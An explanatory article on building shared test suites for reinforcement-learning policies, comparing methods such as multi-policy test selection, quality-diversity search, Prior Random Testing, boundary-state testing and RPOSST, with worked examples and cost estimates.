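Suppose that c is a Breakout position in which the ball will land five squares to the right of the paddle, and the paddle can move one square per step. If the ball lands in three steps, no policy can reach it, and discarding c is correct. If it lands in five steps, a policy can reach it only by moving right at every step. All five policies might wait for one step first, because the paddle is rarely so far from the ball in ordinary play. The rule would then discard c even though it exposes a mistake that every policy in the project makes.

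The two cases have identical tables of results, but a search can tell them apart. Exactly one of the 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences for the first five moves reaches the ball in time. If the game then continues to the tenth step, the recorded moves prove that c is solvable. In the three-step version, the search tries all 27 sequences and loses the ball every time.

We can't justify keeping c by finding a policy that passes a harder version, because the paddle has no time to spare and moving it even one square further away would make the test impossible. The method could work if the ball took seven steps to land and some policy reached it from six squares away but not from five. That would be odd, but policies sometimes fail the easier of two similar situations, as the highway results show.

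A tester whose selection set held only copies of KataGo could likewise have judged its adversary unbeatable, although human amateurs can beat it.

Once a search has shown that c is solvable, c belongs in the suite. It can't help rank the five existing policies, since they all fail it, but it exposes a weakness for the team to fix and would reveal whether a sixth policy had overcome that weakness. Only tests that every policy fails need this search, because a pass has already proved that the others are solvable. If the search runs out of time, the tester can keep c outside the suite and run each new policy on it, since a single pass would prove it solvable.

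## Choosing tests with a set of policies

To build a suite for future policies, Betten and colleagues let a set of existing policies choose the tests. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection (MPTCS), doesn't invent test cases itself. A separate generator supplies candidates, and a selection set of m trained policies determines which ones to keep. For each candidate x, the method works as follows:

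1. Run all m policies from x and record what each one observes and does.
2. Compute a difficulty score from the share of policies that fail.
3. Compute two more numbers from the same runs, the *descriptors* of x. They assign x to one cell of a two-dimensional grid, the *archive*.
4. If x has a higher difficulty score than the test case already in that cell, put x in its place. Otherwise discard x.

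The test cases left in the archive at the end make up the suite. A team that already tests its policies has a generator, an oracle and a way to record runs, so it only needs to add several distinct policies and a choice of descriptors.

### Scoring a candidate

The difficulty score is

difficulty(x) = (number of selection policies that fail x) ÷ m, if at least one of them passes x, and 0 if none does.

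The zero excludes tests that may be impossible. It also caps the score at (m − 1)/m, since a test counts as difficult only if at least one policy has passed it. The scores below use the five policies in the invented table as the selection set.

| Test case | Policies that fail it | Difficulty score |
|---|---|---|
| a | P1 | 0.2 |
| b | P1, P2, P3, P4 | 0.8 |
| c | all five | 0 |
| d | none | 0 |
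| e | P1, P2 | 0.4 |
| f | P3, P4, P5 | 0.6 |

A search on P1 would rank test a above test f, because P1 fails a and passes f, but f scores three times as high as a.

The score counts every policy equally, so it matters whether the policies differ. P3 and P4 have the same results on all six tests. If P4 is a near-copy of P3, it adds no information, and the team would do better to leave it out. Without P4, tests e and f would both score 0.5, so f ranks above e only because P4 is included. Betten and colleagues ask for policies that are both strong and distinct in their behaviour, but the score doesn't measure either.

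### One test per cell

A suite made only of the highest-scoring candidates could be mostly near-copies of one hard situation. The archive prevents this by keeping one test per cell, as long as the descriptors group similar tests in the same cell and separate different ones.

Betten and colleagues wanted descriptors that work in any environment, so they based them on how the selection policies react to a test instead of what the test contains. The first descriptor is the variance between the policies' observations. The test's key fixes every random event, so if all the policies take the same actions, they observe the same things and the variance is zero. The variance grows as the policies' runs diverge.

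The second descriptor measures how unsure the policies are in the starting state. For one policy it is the entropy of the action probabilities,

entropy = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

where p(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. In Breakout, which has three actions, a policy that gives 98% to one action and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.11. A policy that gives each action a third has an entropy of 1.10, the highest possible. MPTCS averages the entropy over the selection set. The policies still take their likeliest action during the test, so the entropy only helps to sort the tests.

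These descriptors can put two unrelated tests in the same cell. Suppose b and f in the invented table produce similar variance and entropy, so they share a cell, and a and e share another. The archive keeps b and e and drops f, although f scores higher than e. P5 passes both b and e, so the suite has lost the only confirmed solvable test that P5 fails.

Ties are another weakness, since with 15 selection policies the score can take only 15 values. A candidate that ties with the test already in its cell doesn't replace it, so many cells keep whichever of several equally hard tests was found first. This does little harm to the finished suite, but it can leave a search without guidance.

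*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem. It searches for scenes in which a robot arm fails to pick up and place an object. The arm is controlled by a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. The score has the same zero rule, but it comes from four runs of one policy. It is the share of failed runs, or zero if all four fail, so it can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. To give the search more guidance, each cell has a threshold that starts at zero and moves a tenth of the way towards each score that exceeds it. After one scene with a score of 0.75, the threshold is only 0.075, so another scene that scores 0.5 is still rewarded. The threshold becomes hard to beat only after the search has found many such scenes in that cell.

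A robot that fails a scene three times out of four is unreliable there, but another robot might succeed every time. Betten and colleagues' score has the opposite limitation. It measures how many policies fail a test, but not how consistently each one fails, because each policy runs each test only once, with one key.

### Where the archive comes from

The archive comes from *quality-diversity search*, a family of algorithms that look for many good solutions that differ from one another, instead of a single best one. A typical use is finding as many ways as possible for a robot to leave a maze. Mouret and Clune introduced the best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The user chooses the features that matter, and the algorithm keeps a grid with one cell for each combination of their values. Each cell stores the best solution found so far for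 its combination, called an *elite*. The algorithm repeatedly picks an elite, alters it, evaluates the result and places it in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

Mazouni and colleagues were the first to apply quality-diversity search to policy testing, in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*. The search normally varies the policy on a fixed task, but they kept the policy fixed and varied the starting situation, so each cell represents a way the policy behaves. In a moon-landing game, for example, the descriptors are where the craft first touches the ground and how fast it is falling at that moment. A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a test came to failing, so they measured quality by the policy's total reward, with lower rewards counting as better.

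Each method had 5,000 tests for each of three tasks, and the whole experiment was repeated ten times. One method, Novelty Search, ignores reward and searches only for behaviour unlike what its earlier tests produced.

| Failures found, compared with random testing | Moon landing | Two-legged robot | Taxi on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | up to 206% more | 30% more | up to 12% more |
| Novelty Search | up to 152% more | 56% more | 23% fewer |
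| MDPFuzz | about the same | 17% more | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites was the only method that found more failures than random testing on all three tasks, so looking for variety didn't reduce the number it found. The evidence that its failures were more varied is weaker. In the moon-landing game, MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with failures than random testing did, but on the other two tasks no method differed clearly from random testing on this measure.

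Even the moon-landing result depends on the measure of variety. The final positions of the failed runs were up to 30% closer together than with random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places but later slid into the same edge of the landscape. These landings count as many failures in an archive sorted by first contact, though an engineer might consider them one.

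The choice of descriptors also affects how many failures a search finds. The experiments on the two-legged robot used four pairs of descriptors, such as the angle of its body and how often both feet leave the ground. With the least helpful pair, MAP-Elites' lead over random testing fell from 30% to 11.5%. Novelty Search's results varied far more, from 90% more failures than random testing to about 20% fewer.

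Choosing good descriptors takes knowledge of the task, which a general method can't assume. A 2026 extension by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, ran each test several times in environments with randomness and derived the descriptors from the differences between runs. According to a summary of Mazouni's thesis from the Norwegian university OsloMet, these descriptors cover how reliable the policy is and how consistent its actions are. This approach found more varied failures without finding significantly fewer, and the paper concludes that quality-diversity search doesn't necessarily need knowledge of the task.

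Betten and colleagues also use general descriptors, but they take them from a single run of each of several policies, rather than from several runs of one policy. They replace a single policy's reward with the difficulty score. MPTCS can therefore cover the ways that more than one policy fails, to the extent that the selection policies differ.

### Filtering candidates or steering the search

A team can use MPTCS in two ways. The simpler is to run an existing generator as usual and then filter its output with MPTCS. Betten and colleagues did this with the failures that MDPFuzz had found in the best policy.

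A filter can't add tests that the generator missed. If the generator keeps only P1's failures, f never reaches the selection set, however many other policies would fail it. Repetitive output also limits the filter's choices, and MDPFuzz's failures tend to be repetitive. Kang and colleagues found that no fuzzer produced the most varied failures on every task and that different fuzzers missed different kinds of failures. They recommend combining several, which would give the filter more to choose from.

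The other way is to use the score and the archive inside the search. For this, Betten and colleagues wrote a simple genetic algorithm:

1. Fill the archive from ordinary starting states until it holds at least 100 test cases.
2. Draw 200 test cases from the archive, favouring those with higher difficulty scores.
3. Alter each one at random. Every field of the state, such as the position of the ball, has a 10% chance of changing, and only to a valid value.
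4. Run all the selection policies on the 200 new test cases, score them and try to place them in the archive.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 1,000 generations.

This search can find f, because it never asks whether P1 in particular fails.

The main experiment compared suites selected using 15 policies with suites of one policy's failures, both drawn from the same candidates. The 20 policies in the evaluation set then ran both kinds of suite. The first column of figures below repeats the single-policy transfer rates for the MDPFuzz candidates, and the other two show how many percentage points selection with 15 policies added.

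| Game | One policy's failures (MDPFuzz) | Gain from 15 policies, MDPFuzz candidates | Gain from 15 policies, genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 42.1% | 5 | 23 |
| Breakout | 23.5% | 17 | 15 |
| Seaquest | 49.8% | 10 | 14 |
| Space Invaders | 87.7% | 6 | 6 |

Selecting tests with 15 policies made the suite harder in all eight comparisons. With the filter, the evaluation policies' failure rate in Breakout rose to only about 40%. The genetic algorithm produced much harder suites. The failure rate rose from 77.4% for one policy's failures to 91.7% for the multi-policy suite in Seaquest, and from 44.3% to about 59% in Breakout. The gain in Space Invaders was small because the failure rate on one policy's failures was already within 12 points of 100%.

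The method adds more than the gains in the last column show. In that experiment the 15 policies also steered the search, so the single policy chose from candidates that were already hard for policies in general. Betten and colleagues note that this inflates the baseline. When a single policy steered its own genetic search in Breakout, its failures had a transfer rate of about 25%, compared with 44.3% here. A team that replaces an ordinary single-policy search with a multi-policy one would therefore raise the transfer rate in Breakout by about 34 percentage points rather than 15. The 25% figure comes from a separate experiment, but both searches ran for 1,000 generations.

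The baseline for the filter doesn't have this problem, because MDPFuzz used only the best policy. The filter's smaller gain in Asterix, 5 points against 23, suggests that MDPFuzz found few tests there that were hard for most policies. In a game like that, the team needs to change how it searches for tests as well as how it selects them.

### How many policies are enough

Each selection policy has to run every candidate, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of policies, m. Betten and colleagues repeated the genetic search with 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 15 and 20 policies. In all four games, more policies gave a harder suite, but each addition helped less than the one before. They relate this to the highest possible score, which rises by 1/(m(m + 1)) when one policy is added to m. That score climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 between two and five policies, but only from 0.8 to 0.95 between five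 and twenty.

A simple model shows why the tests themselves follow a similar pattern. Let θ be the probability that a newly trained policy fails a test, and suppose that any value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally common among the candidates. Among tests with the highest possible score, where exactly one of the m policies passes, the average θ is

m ÷ (m + 2).

If another method shows which tests are solvable, the team can also keep tests that all m policies fail, and their average θ is

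(m + 1) ÷ (m + 2).

| Selection policies | Highest possible score | Failure rate of a new policy, one selection policy passing | Failure rate of a new policy, none passing but known to be solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 67% | 60% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 71% | 86% |
| 10 | 90% | 83% | 92% |
| 15 | 93% | 88% | 94% |
| 20 | 95% | 91% | 95% |

Real candidates won't follow this distribution exactly, and the policies in a real selection set aren't independent if they share a training script. But the model accounts for an odd result in the experiment. In the model, the failures of a single policy have an average θ of two-thirds, compared with 50% for two policies. With two policies, a test gets a positive score only if one fails and the other passes, and in the example of 10,000 states, such tests were barely harder than random ones. Betten and colleagues likewise note that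 two policies don't necessarily select harder tests than one.

Their single-policy baseline had another advantage because it kept a failure if any of 19 other policies passed the test, while a selection set of two had only its own two policies to show that a test was solvable. The comparison therefore understates how well small selection sets can do. Scoring a test and confirming that it is solvable are separate jobs, which also suggests a design that needs less computation. In the model, two policies with a separate solvability check choose tests as hard as those that six policies choose without one.

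The separate check could search through the possible actions, or it could run a larger group of other policies until one of them passes. Running more policies probably takes less compute in MinAtar, where each extra policy runs for at most ten steps per test.

### What the archive adds

Betten and colleagues tested whether the archive makes a suite more varied by comparing the archive's suite with one made of the 2,500 candidates that had the highest difficulty scores. They built both suites with 15 selection policies, ran the 20 evaluation policies on both, and counted how many different observations the policies encountered per test.

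| Different observations per test | Asterix | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2,500 | 10.6 | 14.4 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| Archive | 15.0 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 30.9 |

The archive did better than the top 2,500 tests in three of the four games. The difference was greatest in Space Invaders, because the top 2,500 tests ended almost immediately. In Breakout, the archive did slightly worse. Betten and colleagues suggest that the descriptors may not suit that game, or that the top 2,500 tests were already varied. Breakout has only three actions and no randomness, which may limit how varied any suite can be.

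These counts favour the archive somewhat. One of its descriptors is the variance between observations, so the archive reserves cells for tests in which the policies observe different things. Such tests will produce more observations whether or not they expose different mistakes.

The distribution of passes across the evaluation policies is more useful evidence, because the archive doesn't sort by it. In Asterix, the 20 evaluation policies failed 95% of their 50,000 runs on the top 2,500 tests, and one policy accounted for 91% of the roughly 2,500 passes. That policy therefore passed about nine-tenths of the tests. The other 19 together passed about 225 of their 47,500 runs, a failure rate of 99.5%.

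That suite provides little more information about these 20 policies than a single test would. One policy can do something the others can't, and nearly all of the 2,500 tests detect that same difference. The difficulty score may have caused this. It is highest for tests that exactly one selection policy passes, so if one selection policy has an unusual skill, the search can repeatedly find tests with the highest score by varying the situation that requires that skill. With the archive, the passes in Asterix were spread almost evenly over the evaluation policies.

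In Seaquest the archive helped less. Betten and colleagues measure the spread by applying the same entropy formula to each policy's share of the passes. If all 20 policies had equal shares, the entropy would be 3.0. The Seaquest archive reached 1.6, the value for five policies with equal shares. The evaluation policies failed 94.8% of that suite, so the archive can't have lowered the failure rate by more than about five percentage points.

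Zhao and colleagues also found that searching only for failures tends to return similar ones. They tested three robot policies and gave each method 3,200 robot runs, enough for 800 scenes. A scene is usable if the robot sometimes fails it and sometimes passes. For two of the policies, an optimiser that searched only for failures found about as many usable scenes as their archive method, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. For the third and most robust policy, the archive method found more usable scenes and more varied ones. Zhao and colleagues think that unusual scenes led their method to others that a direct search would have missed.

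Choosing varied scenes without regard to difficulty didn't work either. Scenes drawn evenly from the whole range of settings were varied, but the weakest policy failed every run in all of them, so none was usable.

### When a shared suite pays

Let B be the cost of building a shared suite, R the cost of running it on one policy, and G the cost of a new search for one policy. Testing k policies costs kG with a new search each time and B + kR with the suite. The suite is cheaper when

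k > B ÷ (G − R).

If R is as large as G or larger, the suite never pays.

The experiments of Betten and colleagues allow a rough estimate in simulator steps. The genetic search tries 200 candidates in each of 1,000 generations, or 200,000 in all, and each run lasts at most ten steps. A search with one policy therefore takes up to 2 million steps. With 15 selection policies, running the candidates takes up to 30 million. A suite of 2,500 tests takes up to 25,000 steps per policy. If the 15 policies already exist, the suite pays once the number of policies tested exceeds

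30 million ÷ (2 million − 25,000) ≈ 15.2,

that is, from the 16th policy. The result is close to 15 because building the suite amounts to doing one policy's search 15 times over.

Training each selection policy took 200 million steps, so training 15 took 3 billion, a hundred times as many as running the candidates. If a team trains these policies only to select tests, each one raises the number of later policies needed to break even by about 101. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for tests that last up to 1,000 steps.

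| Simulator steps | Tests of 10 steps | Tests of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| New search for one policy (G) | 2 million | 200 million |
| Running the suite on one policy (R) | 25,000 | 2.5 million |
| Running the candidates on 15 policies | 30 million | 3 billion |
| Training 15 policies | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| The suite pays from policy number, if the 15 exist | 16 | 16 |
| The suite pays from policy number, if the team trains them for this | 1,535 | 31 |

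Few projects will test 1,535 policies for one task, but many could test 31. Training the selection policies is a smaller share of the total work when tests are long, because each candidate test takes more steps to run.

Sharing a suite of ten-step tests can also save only a little computing time, because a new search takes 2 million steps, 1% of the number needed to train the policy being tested. Saving computing time is therefore a weak reason to share a suite in the setting that Betten and colleagues studied, but a much better one where tests are long or the simulator is slow.

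A search that needs fewer episodes per failure postpones or removes the break-even point. The surrogate-guided search of Uesato and colleagues needed about 33 episodes for each humanoid failure once the surrogate was trained. Such a search would find about 75 failures in the time it takes to run a suite of 2,500 tests. A team that needs only a few dozen failures would do better with the search, unless it cuts the suite to a few hundred tests.

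The suite only partly replaces the search, although the formula assumes it does so fully. A search looks for weaknesses in the new policy, including those no other policy has. Betten and colleagues see the suite as a way to catch common weaknesses early in development, so that fewer remain when policies reach the final tests. If the team still runs a full search on each policy it plans to release, k should count only the policies for which the suite made a search unnecessary.

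Many teams will already have selection policies. Simula's *Unlocking the black box*, an article about Betten's research, describes the aim as using the variety of agents produced during development to generate difficult tests for new ones. But Betten and colleagues used only the strongest of the policies they trained, while a team's existing policies include unfinished versions and ones trained with rejected settings. Weak policies raise the scores of tests that a good policy would pass easily, so the suite may measure mistakes that later policies no longer make.

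## Building tests from the task without consulting a policy

Tests selected using existing policies reflect those policies' weaknesses. A tester can avoid this by basing the tests on what makes the task hard. In Breakout, for example, a ball that will land far from the paddle is harder to return than one that will land beside it, and anyone who knows the game can tell this without training a policy.

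*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) turns this idea into a method called Prior Random Testing. The method assumes that harder starting situations cause more failures. It also assumes that failures tend to lie close together, so a new test is more useful if it is unlike the earlier ones. The second assumption comes from adaptive random testing, an older technique for ordinary software.

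### Prior Random Testing, step by step

A test case here is a list of settings for the start of an episode, such as a car's position and speed. The method builds the tests as follows:

1. Give each setting a range, and name the value in that range that makes the task hardest.
2. Draw the first test at random.
3. For each setting, find the value that lies farthest from all the values in earlier tests.
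4. Take the setting where that distance is largest relative to the range, and give the new test that value or one very near it.
5. Keep only the earlier tests with similar values for that setting. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with these tests until every setting has a value.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are enough tests.
7. Apply a mapping that moves the ends of each range to the hardest value, if the ends aren't already the hardest.

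Suppose one setting ranges from 0 to 1, and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The next test uses 1, because it is 0.3 away from the nearest earlier test, farther than any other value in the range. The test after that uses 0.5, the midpoint of the widest gap, which is only 0.2 away from the nearest test. The method tends to pick the ends of a range early because they have a neighbour on only one side.

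Adding a second setting shows what step 5 does. Let the four earlier tests be (0, 0), (0.1, 0.9), (0.3, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.2). The largest distance is still 0.3, in the first setting, so the new test's first value is 1. The method then keeps the two tests closest to 1 in that setting, whose second values are 0.5 and 0.2. The value farthest from both is 1, so the new test is (1, 1), a corner of the space with no earlier test nearby.

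Going to the ends first is right for a task like Cart Pole, where the policy has more trouble if the cart starts far from the centre or the pole leans. In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues expected the hardest start to be in the middle of both ranges, with the car at rest near the bottom of the valley. They therefore used the mapping

F(t) = 0.5 − t if t ≤ 0.5, and 1.5 − t if t > 0.5,

shown here for a range from 0 to 1. It sends both 0 and 1 to 0.5, so the values that the method reaches first become the ones in the middle. The five values 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 become 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. Distances within each half of the range stay the same, so the tests remain evenly spread.

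None of these steps requires running a policy or using a test result, so a team could write the whole list before training begins and use it to test every policy.

### Tests needed to find one failure

Lin and colleagues tried the method on one well-trained policy for each of four tasks. Each policy failed between 56 and 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. G-Model trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, to produce test cases.

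| Tests to first failure | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |

Prior Random Testing needed between 58% and 87% fewer tests than random testing. The fuzzers did worst in Cart Pole, where every passing run earns the same 500 points, so the reward can't show which of them nearly failed.

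MDPFuzz needed the fewest tests in Mountain Car. The policy's failures lay around a starting position of −0.3, although Lin and colleagues had named −0.5 as the hardest. Low rewards surrounded the failures and guided the fuzzer toward them. But both fuzzers began with 2,000 random passing tests, which the counts appear to leave out. With those included, MDPFuzz would need more tests than Prior Random Testing in Mountain Car too.

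The Humanoid result is the weakest. The robot's starting pose has 47 settings, and the advantage over CureFuzz and MAP-Elites could be due to chance. Random testing may also have performed worse than usual by chance. The policy failed 112 of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 890 tests on average, not 1,261. Measured against 890, the saving is about 41%.

Some of the saving comes from spreading the tests evenly, regardless of what the tester believes about difficulty. Suppose all the failures form one block that fills 1/500 of the space. Random testing needs 500 tests on average to hit it. An ideally even search would divide the space into 500 blocks of that size and try each one once, needing about 250 tests on average, so even spacing alone saves about half in this simple case. The savings in the first three tasks are well above that, which suggests that naming the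 hard values helped, though the Humanoid result gives no clear sign that it did.

### Blocks and points

Whether the same hard values work for other policies depends on where those policies fail. Lin and colleagues trained nine policies for Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, using three training algorithms per task, and ran up to 100,000 tests on each policy. When they plotted the failures, some formed solid blocks in the regions they had named as hard, and these blocks appeared with different training algorithms. Other failures were isolated points elsewhere.

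This resembles the invented example of 10,000 states, in which every policy tended to fail in the same 100 hard states and also had accidental failures of its own. If the resemblance holds, tests from the blocks should transfer well and tests from the points should not. The plots are only indirect evidence, because Lin and colleagues did not count the test cases that two policies both failed. Two policies can each have a block of failures at the edge of the space without the blocks overlapping. Lin and colleagues also left out the Humanoid, whose 47 settings have about 140 trillion combinations of extreme values.

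Even in the hard regions, a good policy passes most tests. The Lunar Lander policy first failed after about 70 tests, so running a shared suite made from the raw list would produce mostly passes. The list may be more useful as a source of candidates for Betten and colleagues' selection method because, unlike MDPFuzz's output, it doesn't favour any one policy's weaknesses.

### Testing from the brink of failure

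Another way to find hard situations is to look for moments when one wrong move is fatal. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) did this in Super Mario Bros. with the same depth-first search that can show a level is solvable. The successful run it finds is called the *reference trace*, and the states on that run where the search backtracked from a dead end are called *boundary states*. From a boundary state, one action led only to failure and another led to the end of the level.

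In a small example from the paper, the search starts at s₀ and reaches s₁. Action a leads from s₁ to s₂, and every path the search finds beyond s₂ ends in failure. The search returns to s₁, tries action b and reaches s₇ through s₆. From s₇, action a leads to another dead end and action b reaches the goal. The reference trace is s₀, s₁, s₆, s₇, s₁₀, and the boundary states are s₁ and s₇.

To run a test, the tester replays the recorded moves up to a boundary state and then lets the policy take over. Tappler and colleagues built three suites from these states:

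- The simple suite has one test for each boundary state.
- The interval suite adds tests that start a few steps earlier or later on the reference trace.
- The action-coverage suite goes back k steps from each boundary state and tries every combination of k actions before the policy takes over.

The search, the trace and the choice of starting points need no policy. In a game without randomness, every test in the first two suites is solvable, because following the rest of the reference trace passes it. The third suite may contain unsolvable tests, because its extra actions can leave Mario in a position where he cannot avoid failing.

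In the 2022 experiments, each policy played on for 40 steps, and each test ran ten times. After 80,000 training episodes, a policy that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of the simple suite, while one with the largest set of moves failed about 38%. The second policy failed least at the boundary states early in the level, which it had explored most during training. The interval suite also revealed failures near two boundary states where the simple suite had revealed none, so the results depended on the exact starting point.

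Building tests without consulting a policy doesn't make them equally hard for every policy. Among the policies with the largest set of moves, the one trained on the usual reward was unsafe at the twelfth boundary state. Another, trained on a less frequent reward, was safe there but did worse at most of the other boundary states. In the second level of the game, the policy with two moves was the safest of those tested, but it still failed nearly every time at several boundary states.

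All the tests for a level come from one successful run through it. Zolfagharian and colleagues object that such a run may not lead to every dangerous situation, and Biagiola and Tonella note that the method doesn't generate new configurations of the environment. A team could reduce both problems by searching many levels, or by finding several different runs through each.

Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, extend the idea of a boundary state to the whole environment. They start with a formal model that gives the probability of every outcome of every action. For each state s and action a, they compute V(s, a), the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could still achieve after taking that action. The importance of the state is

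importance(s) = (largest V(s, a)) − (smallest V(s, a)).

If the best action leaves a 99% chance of staying safe and the worst leaves 20%, the importance is 0.79. If every action leaves 20%, the importance is zero, because the policy's choice there makes no difference. The ranking therefore gives low priority to hopeless situations, which a search for difficulty alone would favour. Without randomness, a true boundary state has an importance of 1.

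Only the first ranking is independent of the policy. Pranger and colleagues then record what the policy under test does in the top-ranked states, remove the other actions from the model and compute the ranking again. This lets them prove that the policy is safe when it starts from some states without checking all its decisions, but the later tests are tailored to that policy. A team that wants to reuse one test suite across policies could stop after the first ranking.

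### Do harder situations cause more failures?

Policies often pass a hard situation and fail an easier one. In Eniser and colleagues' highway game, about nine in ten avoidable failures happened in situations where the same policy had passed a harder version. Gross and colleagues found more than 100 such cases in one Cart Pole policy, which balanced the pole from one angle but dropped it from a smaller one.

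These reversals show that a policy can pass a hard test and still fail an easier one. A tester who ran only the hardest cases would miss many failures. Lin and colleagues cite this finding as the reason their method also spreads tests over the rest of the space.

But reversals are weak evidence about how policies perform on average. Eniser and colleagues tried up to 500 harder versions of each failure and counted a reversal if the policy passed any of them. A policy that passed 1% of the harder versions, with each attempt independent, would have more than a 99% chance of passing at least one in 500. So policies could fail harder situations much more often on average and still produce a reversal for almost every failure. In three of the four tasks, the results for Prior Random Testing support the weaker claim that policies fail harder situations more often on average.

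The situations a tester considers hardest may also differ from those that policies handle badly. For example, human amateurs can cope with the rings of stones that defeated KataGo, so a tester listing difficult Go positions would probably have left them out. Tests built from the task avoid the blind spots of a selection set but introduce those of their author, which is a good reason to use both kinds of test.

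### What the tester has to know

For Prior Random Testing, the tester has to choose the settings, their ranges and the hardest values. Extreme values can make a test impossible, so Lin and colleagues checked that the hardest cases in their ranges could be passed. They also published three policies that pass the failed tests in the tasks whose ranges they had changed. A team with a new task might need to train a policy to check that its hardest cases can be passed, although the team would not use that policy to choose the tests.

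The tester also names a hard value for each setting separately, so can't specify that only certain combinations are hard. A cart near the left end of its track is in more danger moving left at top speed than moving right at top speed, but the method gives both cases equal priority because both velocities are at an end of their range.

The search for boundary states needs a simulator, a rule that recognises success and failure, and sometimes a way to treat similar states as the same, for example by ignoring the game clock. It doesn't require anyone to judge how difficult a state is. Restricting the search to a few moves speeds it up but can wrongly label a state as a boundary state, since a player who is trapped when moving only right may be able to escape by moving left. The tests can still be solved, but some are less dangerous than they seem.

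Pranger and colleagues' method requires the most because it needs a complete model of the environment, which most simulators don't provide. Learning a model may be an alternative. *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL* (2024) reports that carefully selecting tests from a learned model found more failures in an experiment on Super Mario Bros.

The relaxations of Eniser and colleagues require less knowledge, since the tester only has to know which changes make a situation easier. But they compare pairs of situations and don't show where the hard ones are in the whole space.

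### Running the same variations on many policies

Once the tests exist, a team needs a way to put each policy into the same situations. *Gimitest*, an open-source tool released by Gross and colleagues, wraps the environment's "reset" and "step" commands so that testers can run their own code just before or after either one. For example, code can set the starting position after a reset, and check for a crash or alter what the policy observes next after a step. The policy and the original environment need no changes, so the same test code works with any policy for that environment. The tool can also log every step for later comparison.

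The tester still has to supply the variations. Gross and colleagues had GPT-4, a 2023 language model, read the source code of Cart Pole, pick out values such as gravity and pole length, and write tests that change them. This could reduce the expert's work, though they demonstrated it only on that simple task. Their testing tool can't yet run tests in parallel, so a large suite could take a long time, and they haven't studied its use with external simulators such as CARLA.

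They also used the tool to test a publicly available Lunar Lander policy from different initial pushes. Random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the push was down and to the right. The Lunar Lander policy that Lin and colleagues had trained themselves failed in the same region. Knowing the task would not have been enough to predict this, because a push down and to the left should be about equally hard unless the terrain makes a difference. The two policies may share a tendency that a list of hard values would not reveal. Running the same pushes on both policies, first on the same terrain and then on its mirror image, would help separate the policies' tendencies from the effect of the terrain.

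## Tests that reveal faults and tests that compare policies

A team may use a shared test suite to find mistakes to fix or to decide which of many policies to release. The same tests rarely serve both purposes well. Suppose 19 of 20 policies fail a test. The test reveals a weakness that nearly all of them share, which helps whoever trains the next policy. But it distinguishes only the policy that passed from the other 19, so it separates 19 of the 190 pairs of policies. A test that ten of the policies fail separates 100 pairs.

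If k of n policies fail a test, the test separates k(n − k) pairs of policies. This number is greatest when half the policies fail and zero when all or none do. In the invented table of five policies and six tests, test b has the highest difficulty score but separates only four of the ten pairs, the same number as test a, which only P1 fails. Tests e and f separate six pairs each, and test c separates none.

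The difficulty score of Betten and colleagues is therefore better suited to finding faults than to comparing policies. With 15 selection policies, a test with the highest possible score separates only 14 of the 105 pairs of policies, while a test that seven policies fail separates 56.

### RPOSST

Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, worked on comparing policies to choose one for release in *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (2023). Sony AI's racing agent played against the public in the video game Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023. According to Sony AI's *RPOSST* (2023), the developers had to choose one policy from hundreds of good ones and could not race them all in every situation that players might create.

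Their method, RPOSST (robust population optimization for a small set of test cases), picks a few tests whose combined score comes close to the score on a much larger pool. It needs some *tuning policies* that have already run every test in the pool. Their results fill a matrix A, in which Aᵢⱼ is the average result of policy j on test i. The short suite consists of m tests with weights w that add up to one. Its error for policy j is

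error = | Σ wᵢAᵢⱼ − Σ σᵢAᵢⱼ |,

where the first sum covers the m chosen tests and the second covers the whole pool. The weights σ describe how much the team cares about each test in the pool.

Sony AI illustrates this with five policies that race five opponents, both numbered from weakest to strongest. Each policy scores +1 against opponents with a lower number than its own, 0 against the one with the same number and −1 against the others, so the five averages are −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8. If the team can test against only one opponent, the strongest is a poor choice because it gives policy 4 a score of −1 instead of 0.4, an error of 1.4. With opponent 3, the largest error is 0.6. Opponents 2 and 4 together, weighted equally, give scores of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which put all five policies in the right order with no error above 0.2.

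### Choosing tests against an adversary

The team doesn't know which policies it will test in future, or whether its priorities will change. Game designers might later ask for fewer collisions, for example, or allow riskier driving. RPOSST prepares for both kinds of uncertainty by treating the choice of tests as a game of many rounds:

1. The tester proposes m tests and their weights.
2. The program draws N pairs at random, each made up of a tuning policy and a set of priorities σ.
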